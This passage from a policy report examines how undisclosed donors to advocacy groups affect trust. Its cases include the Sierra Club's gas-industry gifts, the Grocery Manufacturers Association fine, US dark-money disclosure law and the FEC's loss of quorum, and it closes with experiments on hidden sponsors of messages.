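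| 2011 | $97.8 million | $91.2 million | $52.2 million |
| 2012 (disclosure in February) | not available | $101.5 million | $56.9 million |
| 2013 | $98.2 million | $97.9 million | $63.4 million |
| 2014 | $104.4 million | $102.1 million | $64.6 million |

The Club's income in 2013 was almost the same as in 2011, and its net assets grew in the year of the disclosure. These totals cannot rule out that some members stopped giving in protest, because one large donor can make up for many small ones. In July 2011, Michael Bloomberg's foundation had announced $50 million over four years for the coal campaign, a gift that Time described as not anonymous. No one appears to have polled members or the public about the Club's credibility before and after the disclosure.

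The Sierra Club's later reported decline in membership is too distant from its undisclosed donations to show whether they damaged public trust. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, the New York Times reported in 2025 that the Club had lost 60 percent of the four million members and supporters it had in 2019, and blamed internal strife over its broader social agenda. In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, the Club's new director, Blackford (2025), replied that it had changed how it counts members, which made comparisons difficult, and that it had 3.38 million members and supporters, including its active email lists.

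### What the new gift policy lets members see

Brune said in his statement that the board rewrote its gift policy when it ended the Chesapeake funding, and ruled out money from all fossil fuel companies and their executives. The version that the Club adopted in May 2020 closes the loopholes that the Chesapeake gifts had used (Sierra Club, 2020). The Club refuses anonymous gifts from companies. It also treats an executive's personal gift as a corporate one if the business appears to be the source of the money or to control it, or if the business will benefit significantly. McClendon's cheques would probably have counted as corporate gifts under the last test. A committee must approve any gift of $1 million or more, and the Club turns away recognised major polluters.

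Individuals can still give anonymously. The executive director tells the board's executive committee the donors' names orally, and other directors can ask for them, but directors and staff must promise confidentiality and face discipline for breaking it. The Club will also consider gifts whose source it does not know, if it reports to the board on its efforts to find out. The policy therefore relies on the Club's leaders to check for compromising donors, and members have to trust their judgement. That falls short of the open debate McSherry wanted, though members do elect the board.

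### The allegation of Russian money

The secrecy that helped the Club accept gas companies' money also made it harder for environmental groups to refute the charge that they were taking Russian money to fight gas. Russia sells gas to Europe and competes with American producers, so it had an obvious motive to slow fracking elsewhere.

Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then NATO's secretary general, gave the allegation prominence in June 2014, during a question session at the London think tank Chatham House (Rasmussen, 2014, *The Future of NATO*). After an audience member urged Europe to invest in shale gas, Rasmussen said allies had told him that Russia "engaged actively" with environmental organisations opposed to shale gas, as part of its disinformation operations. He added, "That is my interpretation", according to Energy Voice. He named neither the allies nor the organisations. A coalition of environmental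 groups responded with an angry open letter (Natural Gas News, *Environmental Groups React Angrily to NATO Chief's Charges*). Greenpeace pointed out that Russia had jailed 30 people from one of Greenpeace's protest ships the year before.

The American allegations were more specific. In the summer of 2017 Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, and his colleague Randy Weber wrote to the US Treasury asking it to investigate. According to The Texas Tribune (2017), they alleged that a Bermuda company called Klein Ltd. had sent $23 million of Russian money to the Sea Change Foundation in San Francisco in 2010 and 2011, and that Sea Change had then given millions to groups opposed to fracking. They named the Sierra Club as one of the recipients. In its announcement, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee quoted Smith as saying it was "clear" that Russia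 was funding US environmental groups. The letter was more cautious, and in the passage that Oil & Gas 360 reproduced, Smith and Weber wrote only that the money "appears to move" as anonymous donations.

The evidence came from a December 2015 report by Big Green Radicals, a project of the Environmental Policy Alliance. According to The Washington Times (2017), a conservative newspaper, the report traced Klein's creation to two employees of a Bermuda law firm and argued that they had ties to Russian investments. This showed at most that Klein and the Russian investments had some lawyers in common. An earlier Washington Times article (2017) acknowledged that Russia had a motive but said that proving the link was "another matter". According to the left-wing site AlterNet, Klein's lawyer called the allegations "completely false and irresponsible", and Sea Change denied receiving Russian money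 and said that it did not earmark its grants for anti-fracking campaigns.

The timing also counts against the idea that Russian money started the opposition. New York's chapter formed its task force after hearing from local members in 2008 and demanded a ban in 2009, before the alleged transfers. During the alleged transfers, the national Club's board still supported gas as a transition fuel. Russian money could have strengthened an existing campaign, as Bloomberg's grant did for the Philippine regulator, but nobody has published proof that any arrived.

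In September 2017, Smith's committee asked Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company for records of Russian entities that might have bought anti-fracking advertisements, according to Fortune's *Facebook, Twitter Asked About Russian Influence On Fracking* (2017). The committee's Republican staff reported in March 2018 that accounts run by a Russian propaganda operation had posted thousands of messages about American energy. This is good evidence of Russian interest in the subject, but it does not show that a US environmental group took Russian money. The Treasury does not appear to have published any finding on Klein.

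US law requires private foundations such as Sea Change to publish their donors' names, so anyone could see that Klein was a donor. No law required Klein to publish the names of its owners, so neither the accusers nor the accused could settle where Klein's money came from. Readers of the accusers' report, Big Green Radicals, could not tell who had paid for it either. In 2014, a listener secretly recorded Richard Berman, the public relations executive who ran the Environmental Policy Alliance, assuring energy executives that donors to his nonprofits had total anonymity.

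### A trade association that hid its members

In November 2013, Washington State voted on Initiative 522, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade body for companies such as PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and Nestlé, gave $11 million to the campaign against it. State filings listed the association as the donor, but the money came from a separate "Defense of Brands" account, for which the association had asked members for special contributions. Members had been criticized in 2012 after filings showed them funding the opposition to a similar measure in California. Prosecutors had internal documents showing that the association meant the new account to shield members from similar criticism.

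Washington's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, sued the association in October 2013, less than three weeks before the vote. The association quickly registered a political committee and named its contributors, including PepsiCo, Nestlé and Coca-Cola, which had each given more than $1 million. Voters rejected the initiative by about 51 to 49 percent. The association's side won even though the names came out before polling day, unlike in Colorado's 2026 primary. This does not show that voters were indifferent to the disclosure, because the margin was small and the initiative's opponents had far more money for advertising. Monsanto, which sells genetically modified seed, had given the campaign against the initiative about $5 million under its own name.

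In 2016 a trial judge found that the association had intentionally broken the state's disclosure law, fined it $6 million and tripled the fine to $18 million. An appeals court struck out the tripling, but the Washington Supreme Court restored the finding of intent in 2020. In January 2022 the same court upheld the full $18 million by five votes to four, rejecting the association's argument that the fine was unconstitutionally large for a reporting offence. By then the association had renamed itself the Consumer Brands Association. Several big members, including Nestlé and Campbell Soup, had left in 2017 and 2018. Their disagreements with it were mostly about food policy, including its resistance to labelling, and there is little sign that they left because of the concealment.

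### A soda tax with named donors on both sides

In November 2014 voters in Berkeley, California, approved a tax of one cent per ounce on sugary drinks with about three quarters of the vote. The American Beverage Association, which represents the soft drink companies, spent more than $2 million against it, and Bloomberg gave several hundred thousand dollars to the supporters. California's campaign filings named both. The local supporters made their opponent's funding part of their argument by calling their campaign Berkeley vs. Big Soda.

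Knowing who the funders were did not decide the vote everywhere. San Francisco voted on a similar tax the same day, and the beverage association spent even more against it there. About 55 percent voted in favour, but the proposal needed two thirds. Berkeley is also one of the most liberal cities in the country, and a campaign against soft drink companies might have won there whoever paid for it. Open funding did allow each side to attack the other's donor before the vote, without needing a leak or a lawsuit to identify them. Voters in such a dispute can weigh the donors' motives, and a company protecting its sales is easier to attack than a billionaire who doesn't sell soft drinks.

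### Public grants with contested terms

The European Union's environment fund, LIFE, helps pay the running costs of around 30 environmental groups each year, and the European Commission lists the grants in a public database. In early 2025, members of the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, objected to what the groups had promised to do with the money. Each grant agreement included a work programme, and some described plans to lobby members of the Parliament for green legislation. The critics argued that the Commission was paying campaigners to put pressure on the legislators who vote on its proposals.

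The groups answered that they had written the programmes themselves, that the law creating LIFE allowed such grants, and that public money helped them counter industry's much larger lobbying budgets. The Commission's budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, acknowledged to Parliament in January that it had been inappropriate for some Commission departments to sign agreements that committed groups to lobbying members of Parliament. In April the Commission said that some work programmes had contained "undue lobbying activities".

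The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, reported the same month. It examined nongovernmental organisations of all kinds, which had received €7.4 billion under the EU's main internal policies between 2021 and 2023, and found that the published information on this funding was fragmented and unreliable. The Commission had not clearly disclosed some of the advocacy its grants supported, and it relied largely on the organisations' own declarations about whether they counted as nongovernmental. The auditors mainly criticised the Commission's records and checks, not the groups' conduct. Parliament's leaders agreed in June to set up a working group to examine the grants.

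As with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, the donor's name was public and critics objected to the terms of the funding, so a donor list alone would not have answered their objections.

### Which audiences reacted

The Sierra Club was the only recipient whose own side led the complaints. Its chapters had spent years fighting the industry that was paying the national office, and the national office had asked one of them to keep quiet about it. The Philippine regulator's allies and most European environmental groups' partners stood by them, but in those cases the donor wanted roughly what the recipient's supporters wanted. A hidden donor seems to anger members most when its interests conflict with theirs. Secrecy made that anger worse, and for some members the later denials mattered as much as the gifts.

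Legislators led the attacks over Russian money and the EU grants, and most of them already disagreed with the groups they accused. They did not need strong evidence. Smith's committee could point to a motive, a Bermuda company and a report from an advocacy group that also hid its donors, while the European critics could cite signed agreements and a partial admission from the Commission. In Washington State, the attorney general and the courts acted under a disclosure law, so the association's critics did not need to show that anyone had lost trust in it.

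In all of these disputes, the general public's reaction is the hardest to observe. Voters in Washington and Berkeley had the donors' names before they voted, but no one separated the effect of the names from that of the advertising, the subject or the city's politics. Sierra Club supporters could have left without it showing in the group's published member counts or income.

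## US disclosure law since 2010

Washington State could fine the Grocery Manufacturers Association because state law required the association to name the companies funding its campaign. If the association had instead spent its members' ordinary dues on a race for Congress, federal law would not have required it to name them. This gap in federal law developed without anyone planning it, through two court rulings in 2010, older rules for nonprofits, and Congress's repeated failure to pass a law that would close it.

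### Members' safety and voters' interest

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general went to court to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from the state, and demanded a list of its members there. The NAACP had evidence that members lost their jobs and received threats when their names became known. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state's interest in the list was not strong enough to justify deterring people from joining.

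In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that candidates and political committees report their donors. It reasoned that disclosure would show voters which interests a candidate was likely to serve, help the public spot later favours to donors, and help officials enforce contribution limits. The Court allowed exemptions for groups that could show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals, and the Socialist Workers Party won one in 1982.

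The two precedents conflict less than they seem to. In *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the Arizona Supreme Court distinguished a hostile official's demand for a group's entire membership list from a rule that applies to everyone who spends money on elections. That distinction is harder to apply to a modern advocacy group, which may lobby, educate and campaign from one bank account, because its donors are partly like the NAACP's members and partly like a candidate's backers.

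*Buckley* also narrowed the law to keep it from covering ordinary debate about policy. Groups whose main purpose was not elections had to report only messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. An advertisement that attacks a politician's record and ends with "call her and complain" can therefore escape rules that would apply if it ended with "vote her out".

### How two rulings made secrecy useful

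Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government could not stop corporations, including nonprofit ones, from spending money on elections independently of candidates. Eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure requirements. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that prompt disclosure would let citizens see whether officials were "in the pocket" of moneyed interests.

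Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt candidates, gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt them either. The ruling made super PACs possible by striking down the $5,000 annual limit on such gifts, but it kept the requirement to report donors.

Neither ruling gave anyone a right to spend secretly. But 501(c)(4) groups had never had to publish their donors' names, and until 2010 most of them could not use their general funds to urge a vote for a candidate. After the rulings they could do that, and could also pass unlimited sums from their donors to super PACs. The prompt disclosure Kennedy had described gave citizens the name of an organisation, but often no information about who funded it.

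The rule that campaigning must not be a 501(c)(4) group's primary activity is weaker than it sounds. Denes, Scanlon and Schulz (2022) point out in *Disclosure in Democracy* that a group can satisfy it by giving half its money to other nonprofits. Suppose a group raises $10 million, spends $4.9 million on elections and grants the remaining $5.1 million to a second 501(c)(4) group for general purposes. The second group can spend just under half of that grant, about $2.5 million, on elections. Roughly $7.4 million of the original $10 million then goes to campaigns, although each group spends less than half of its money on them.

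### Counting the money

Denes and colleagues estimate that dark money in congressional races rose from $23 million in 2008 to $329 million in 2018, or from 7 to 47 percent of the interest group spending they tracked. They started with election committees that had spent at least $1 million independently, then searched tax records and the internet and found 118 related nonprofits. The method probably counts some money whose donors the committees did name, since a super PAC tied to a nonprofit can also have individual donors, but it misses small groups and issue advertisements. Vandewalker's figure of $1.9 billion for 2024 includes the presidential race and uses a different method, so it is not directly comparable.

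The groups spent most heavily in the last months before elections, and their tax returns usually appeared months afterwards. About a fifth of S&P 500 companies voluntarily reported giving to such groups, a total of $142 million in 2017, though the groups themselves did not have to disclose the donations.

Dark money advertising seems to win votes. Denes and colleagues compared voting precincts on either side of television market borders, where neighbours see different advertisements, and linked a 10 percent increase in dark money advertising to 1.8 percent more votes for the candidate it favoured. But politicians who benefited from it were less likely to win re-election. *Disclosure in Democracy* suggests that voters were punishing them for serving donors instead of constituents, though the data do not show that voters knew who had paid for the advertisements. Another possibility is that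 dark money goes to close races, where incumbents are more likely to lose anyway.

Dark money was also somewhat scarcer where newspaper circulation was higher. That fits the idea that groups avoid places where reporters might expose them, though areas with strong newspapers differ from others in many ways.

### Federal attempts to name the donors

The most important lawsuit over nonprofits' own election spending arose from Ohio's 2012 Senate race. Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) group co-founded by the Republican strategist Karl Rove, spent millions of dollars against the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown, and named no donors. One donor had promised $3 million for the Ohio race. But a 1980 FEC regulation required a group to name only donors who gave money for the specific advertisement it was reporting, and very few donors give money that way.

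Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, challenged the regulation. In 2018 a federal judge struck it down as narrower than the law Congress had written, which also covered people who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections generally. An appeals court agreed in 2020. Under the old rule, the Ohio donor could stay anonymous because nobody had matched the cheque to a specific commercial. That is no longer enough to avoid disclosure, but the reports still don't name donors whose gifts are unrestricted.

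Tax rules, by contrast, came to require less disclosure. In 2018 the Treasury stopped requiring 501(c)(4) groups to send the IRS the names of their large donors. Montana and New Jersey sued, and a federal judge set the change aside in 2019 because the government had not first asked for public comment. The government then asked for comment and adopted the rule in May 2020. It argued that the IRS did not need the names to collect taxes and that holding them risked a leak. The IRS had previously released by mistake a donor list from the National Organization for Marriage, which opposed same-sex marriage, and in 2014 the government paid $50,000 to settle the group's lawsuit. The public had never had access to the names, so the 2020 rule did not reduce what voters could learn, but it made it harder for tax officials to notice a suspicious donor without opening an examination.

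The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats first introduced in 2010, would have required groups that spend on elections to name their large donors. Later versions also covered donors who gave through an intermediary. The House passed the bill in June 2010, but that September it received 59 votes in the Senate, one fewer than it needed to end debate. It failed in the Senate again in 2012 and in 2022, when the vote was 49–49. No Republican senator voted for it in any of those years. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, but not the 60 seats that would let them end debate alone.

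### *Bonta* and confidential lists

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) concerned charities rather than elections. California required charities that raised money in the state to send its attorney general the part of their federal tax return that listed major donors. The state said it wanted the lists to detect fraud and would keep them confidential, but it had not kept them all confidential. The Thomas More Law Center, a conservative Christian legal group that also sued, said in a court filing that the attorney general's office had wrongly classed about 1,800 of the forms as public and had left 350,000 confidential documents where anyone could open them by changing one digit in a web address.

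The Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down California's requirement that charities give the state a list of their major donors, and the ruling applied to all charities. The Court held that California had to show that it needed every charity's list and could not get the information by less intrusive means, such as asking for a list when it investigated a particular charity. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority gave donors "only too happy to publicize their names" the same protection as the NAACP's frightened members.

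The Supreme Court took up confidential donor lists again in April 2026, when it unanimously allowed First Choice, a religious anti-abortion counselling centre, to sue over a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general for its donors' names, addresses and employers, according to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026). The state wanted to ask donors whether they had mistakenly believed that the centre provided abortions. The ruling established only that First Choice could bring its case. Neither this ruling nor *Bonta* struck down an election law, but *Bonta*'s requirement that a rule closely fit its purpose gave opponents of state election laws a new argument.

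### States that follow the money to its source

In 2022, 72 percent of Arizona voters approved Proposition 211, according to KJZZ's *AZ Supreme Court upholds voter-approved dark money law* (2026). It applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on advertising and other media in statewide races, or more than $25,000 in others. Suppose Example Action, the invented nonprofit from the first section, wanted to use part of its unnamed donor's $1 million for advertisements in a race for governor of Arizona. It would first have to warn the donor, who would have 21 days to refuse. If the donor refused, Example Action could still spend the money on research. If the donor consented or did nothing, the group would have to name the donor in its report, since the law covers anyone who gave more than $5,000. If the money had come through another organisation, the group would have to report both the original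 donor and the intermediary. It would also have to show its top three original donors in the advertisements.

The law therefore makes donors choose between staying anonymous and taking part in the campaign, unless disclosure would put them at serious risk of physical harm. A donor that passes on other people's money must reveal its sources only if the receiving group asks in writing. Nothing expressly requires the group to ask, a gap that the Arizona Supreme Court called curious.

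Two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors challenged the measure under the state constitution. On 29 June 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court left it in force, with three of the seven justices dissenting in part. The majority noted that Arizona had required campaign money to be made public since before statehood. It returned one claim to the trial court, where the plaintiffs may try to show that disclosure would expose their donors to threats or harassment. Holtzman Vogel's *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed*, from the plaintiffs' law firm, called the decision a landmark for donor privacy, even though the plaintiffs lost most of the case. The state's legislative leaders have a separate challenge, which the same court allowed to go ahead in 2025 (KJZZ's *AZ Supreme Court* (2025)).

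A measure that more than 75 percent of San Francisco voters approved in 2019 requires certain political committees to list their top three contributors in their advertisements. If any of those contributors is itself a committee, the advertisement must also list that committee's top two contributors (Campaign Legal Center, *Defending Campaign Finance Disclosure in San Francisco*). One advertisement could therefore have to list nine names. A federal appeals court declined to block the rule in 2023 (Graber 2023, *No on E v. David Chiu*), and the US Supreme Court refused to hear the case in October 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *No on E, San Franciscans Opposing the Affordable Housing Production Act*).

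Other challengers have mostly lost too. Alaska requires large donors to reveal the "true source" of their money, whereas ordinary laws would list only the nonprofit that passed it on (Alaska Public Media's *U.S. Supreme Court may consider Alaska's 'dark money' disclosure rules* (2024)). A federal appeals court upheld Alaska's law in 2024, and another upheld New Mexico's in 2025, partly because New Mexico lets donors keep their money out of election spending. The court that upheld New Mexico's law had ruled in 2023 for a Wyoming gun rights group that could not tell from that state's law which donors it had to name. In July 2026 the Alaska Policy Forum, which had lost in Alaska's highest court, asked the US Supreme Court to consider its case (U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Policy Forum v. Alaska Public Offices Commission* (2026)). One question in the case is whether a state may demand donors'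 names from a group that discusses an issue relevant to an election without discussing the election itself (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Alaska Policy Forum v. Alaska Public Offices Commission*). If the justices said no, many state laws would cover little more than explicit appeals for votes.

These laws apply to state and local contests, because federal law governs races for Congress and the presidency. None of them could have required disclosure of the $2 million that paid for the advertisements in Colorado's 2026 congressional primary.

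### The argument over donor privacy

Defenders of anonymity first argue that disclosure can endanger donors. A worker at a chemical company who supports a campaign for stricter limits on its products, for example, has reason to avoid publicity. Supporters of disclosure usually accept that some donors need protection but argue for exceptions instead of general secrecy. Courts ask for evidence, and the Rio Grande Foundation, which challenged New Mexico's law, did not have enough to show that its donors would probably suffer threats or reprisals. Such evidence is hard for a new group to provide because its donors have never been public and so have never suffered for it.

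Upper Midwest Law Center and Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Brief for Amici Curiae Upper Midwest Law Center* (2026), which supports the Alaska Policy Forum, argues that the names mislead because disclosure laws treat a donor to an organisation as the sponsor of an advertisement that the donor may never have seen. It says voters learn no more from such a name than they would from "the graphic designer, the printer, or the mail carrier". The argument is strongest for a large charity with many causes, and for donors several steps removed from the advertiser. It is weak for a group that campaigns on one issue and gets most of its money from a few people, who presumably know what they are funding. Arizona's notice period also addresses much of this objection. The state's highest court read the law as naming only donors who had a chance to refuse, although it conceded that the text does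 not specify who must warn a donor further up the chain.

The brief also argues that an idea, unlike a politician, cannot be corrupted, so the case for disclosure fails when a group speaks only about issues or a ballot measure. But preventing corruption was only one of the reasons the Court gave for disclosure in *Buckley*. Voters deciding on a soda tax may want to know that soft drink companies paid for the campaign against it. Justice Antonin Scalia, usually an ally of the people now defending anonymity, wrote more broadly in a 2010 case about petition signatures that standing up in public for one's political acts fosters "civic courage".

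The two sides also disagree about whether voters use the information. In a Supreme Court filing in *No on E v. Chiu* for two professors who study campaign finance, Sherman (2024) argued that the best social science finds no meaningful public benefit from rules like San Francisco's. The Campaign Legal Center, which defended the rules, told the appeals court that a growing body of research shows names on advertisements help people vote knowledgeably.

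Donor privacy is a right to withhold names, so a risk advocacy group whose donors agree can publish them at any time, without waiting for the courts to settle these questions. The law explains why secrecy is common and why many insiders regard it as normal, but a group that keeps its donors secret does so because it or its donors chose to.

### The Commission that could not act

From 1 May 2025, and throughout the 2026 midterm campaign, the FEC had too few members to enforce the law. It has six seats and needs four votes for important decisions. President Trump had fired one Democratic commissioner and two Republicans had resigned. A third Republican left in the autumn, leaving only two Democrats. According to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), the agency could not investigate suspected violations, formalise audits, issue fines, write rules, give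 formal legal guidance or hold public meetings.

People could still file complaints, including those about AI super PACs in 2026, but the FEC commissioners could not vote to investigate or dismiss them. By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Complaints about the midterms were not near the limit, but they were behind older cases in the queue. The delay also hurt groups that had done nothing wrong, because the agency could not clear them.

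The law lets someone whose complaint goes unanswered sue the FEC and, if the agency ignores a court order to act, sue the accused group directly. Senate Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for Senate races, brought two such suits over delayed complaints. In both, the FEC filed a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), which said it had too few commissioners for a quorum.

The staff kept publishing campaign finance reports and flagging missing data, so journalists could trace money as far as the filings showed it. But there were no more official judgements on whether a filing was honest. This matters most for pass-throughs, because outsiders can't demand bank records and so can rarely prove that one illegally hid a donor.

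On 7 December 2026 the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the Federal Election Commission back to four members. All four would have to agree on every important decision. Even a full Commission often split along party lines, as Greenwood notes. Michael Beckel, who works on campaign finance reform at Issue One, welcomed the return of "a referee" in the group's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, but added that the rules were "full of holes".

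### Messages outside the rules

Disclosure law covers some kinds of political messages much better than others. The table shows what federal rules require when a 501(c)(4) group pays for the message.

| Message | Must it identify the payer? | Must the group report the spending to the FEC? | Which donors must the group name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisement urging a vote against a candidate | Yes | Yes | Those who gave to influence federal elections |
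| Television advertisement that names a candidate shortly before the vote but does not urge one | Yes | Yes, above $10,000 | Those who gave for such advertisements |
| The same advertisement six months earlier | Yes, under broadcasting rules | No | None |
| Influencer's paid post about a policy | No | No | None |
| Email to supporters or reporters about a policy | No | No | None |

An issue advertisement argues about a policy without asking people to vote for or against a candidate. Federal law treats one like a campaign advertisement only if it names a candidate, runs on broadcast, cable or satellite television or radio, and appears within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Online videos are not covered. Some states go further, such as New Mexico, whose law can require a group to name its donors if it merely mentions a candidate close to an election. For that reason,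 the Liberty Justice Center, which represents the Rio Grande Foundation, is asking the US Supreme Court to overturn the New Mexico law.

Federal election rules do not clearly require paid social media influencers to disclose political payments, even when they urge followers to vote a certain way. A super PAC that hires an influencer must report the expense, but the entry may name only the marketing firm that arranged the deal. California has required influencers to disclose political payments since 2024, but only for posts about candidates and ballot measures in the state.

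Email has even fewer rules. A political committee that sends more than 500 similar emails must state who paid for them, but a 501(c)(4) group need not. Federal lobbying law requires lobbyists to report their direct contacts with officials, but not what they spend persuading the public to contact them. A group could therefore pay people to write to journalists, scientists or online creators about a dangerous product without any public record. To find out who was behind it, someone would have to ask the sender or get a leaked copy of the contract.

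## Experiments on hidden sponsors and anonymous advertisements

In the disputes over gas money, tobacco grants and food labels, nobody could separate the effect of a hidden donor from everything else happening at the time. Researchers can isolate that effect in an experiment by writing a message, telling randomly chosen people different things about who paid for it, and comparing their reactions. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the information about the money.

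Researchers have run experiments on hidden sponsors using front groups, drug trials and election advertisements. Most of the election experiments measure what people think of a candidate. Few measure trust in the organisation that paid for the message, so they provide only indirect evidence about advocacy groups. In these experiments, a message from a group with unnamed donors tends to persuade well while nobody mentions the donors, but once somebody does, the group or the candidate it supports tends to lose support.

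### Front groups before and after exposure

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) is one of the oldest experiments and the closest to this report's question. It followed 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest for four weeks. The researchers used three real groups whose names suggested the opposite of what the groups lobbied for. The National Wetlands Coalition, which had ExxonMobil among its sponsors, opposed federal limits on building in wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare, which the drug company Merck helped to fund, opposed federal control of prescription prices. Keep America Beautiful, which had Pepsi-Cola among its backers, preferred voluntary clean-ups to laws against litter. The researchers assigned each student to a group that opposed a government policy the student liked.

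In the first week, the students rated the group and one of its corporate sponsors before reading anything about them. In the third week, they read a press release of about 440 words that the researchers had based on the group's website. In the fourth week, they read a news story of the same length that revealed the sponsor and its motives. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

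| | At the start | After the press release | After the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Support for the policy the group opposed | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |

The press release made the group look more credible and reduced the students' support for the policy. The news story then reversed nearly all of the drop in support and left the group's credibility 0.60 points below where it had started, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. The sponsor's credibility had not risen significantly after the press release, since the students did not yet know of its role, but it also fell after the news story.

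These results need care when applied to risk advocates. The news story told the students both that a corporation was paying and that the group was working against the cause its name implied. A risk advocacy group with secret donors usually does campaign for what it says it wants, so a reporter could reveal only the money. The loss in this experiment is therefore probably larger than secrecy alone would cause. No students knew about the sponsor from the beginning, so the gain in the third week may have come entirely from the arguments. Every student read the exposé, so there was no comparison group in the final week. Pfau and colleagues also warned that undergraduates have less settled opinions than older people, and that readers outside a study rarely give a press release this much attention.

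In the second week, 116 of the students had read a general warning about front groups, while the other 88 had read an unrelated opinion column. Psychologists call this kind of warning inoculation, because it exposes people to a weak form of an argument so that they can resist a stronger one later. The students who read the warning kept modestly more of their support for the policy after the press release (5.45 against 5.13), but the warning did not significantly change their rating of the front group. General publicity about dark money may therefore make people harder to persuade without making them trust any particular group less. The researchers had attributed the warning to an invented organisation, Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, and the students knew as little about its backers as about those of the front groups.

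Harrison (2013) returned to inoculation in *Building Resistance to Front Group Stealth*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, where Pfau's team had worked. Harrison tried to combine inoculation with a theory of the shortcuts people use when they are not paying close attention.

Front groups can also make people less sure of the facts. In an experiment about global warming, people who used the websites of fake grassroots organisations, which corporations sponsor to resemble citizens' movements, became less certain about its causes and humans' role in it than people who used genuine grassroots sites.

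### Doctors and the funders of drug trials

Doctors are used to seeing a funder's name next to a claim and are trained to judge the claim on its merits. In that respect they are more like the officials and specialist reporters who follow an advocacy group's work than like television viewers.

*Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* reports a small experiment in which 50 hospital clinicians read a made-up account of an antidepressant study. Some of them also learned that the work involved financial conflicts of interest, a ghostwriter, and a "key opinion leader", the industry's term for an influential doctor it cultivates. Those clinicians scored the study about 31 percent lower for credibility than the others did, a very large difference (1.4 standard deviations), and were much less likely to recommend the drug. Nothing in the account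 suggested that the data were wrong, but the clinicians did not separate the honesty of the presenter from the truth of the data. Because the three disclosures came together, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the concealment involved in ghostwriting.

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs, randomly varying each trial's rigor and what the summary said about its funding. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But when a drug company had paid for a trial, they considered it less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug, whatever the trial's actual quality. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the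 National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

The doctors knew that the trials were fictional and that the researchers were studying the role of funding disclosure, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of the New England Journal of Medicine, which published the experiment. So some may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give.

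Later trials in medicine did not confirm the result. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that this information had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists assessed a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug, and disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they considered it. The researchers noted that this indifference contrasted with the psychiatrists' stated attitudes to the drug industry. The psychiatrists were more critical when the trial reported a good result for the drug. Those who received visits from drug company representatives, or money from a company, found the trial more credible.

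One explanation is that the American doctors had reason to look for the funding line, and that many doctors otherwise skim past it. If so, the readers best equipped to use disclosure need a prompt to do so. The comparison with advocacy is limited, because a drug company's stake in a trial of its own product is far more obvious than the stake of most donors to risk advocates.

### Attack advertisements from groups nobody knows

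After the court rulings of 2010 allowed unlimited spending by outside groups, political scientists began testing advertisements from organisations that viewers had never heard of. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an attack advertisement from an unknown group and varied the amount and format of the information they received about the interests behind it. Viewers who learned the donors' identities discounted the advertisement and supported the attacked candidate more. The format seemed to matter too, though the evidence for this was weaker. The experiment was also one of the few to measure trust in the group itself, and it found that telling people the group did not disclose its donors could undermine the group's credibility.

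*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that a fictional attack advertisement was more effective when its sponsor was an unknown group than when it was a candidate. That advantage disappeared when participants learned about the group's donors, either from a news report or from a disclaimer in the advertisement. When nobody drew attention to the missing donor names, the group even seemed more trustworthy than the candidate's campaign. A plausible explanation is that viewers know why a candidate wants to damage a rival but may not see a motive behind a group with a bland patriotic name.

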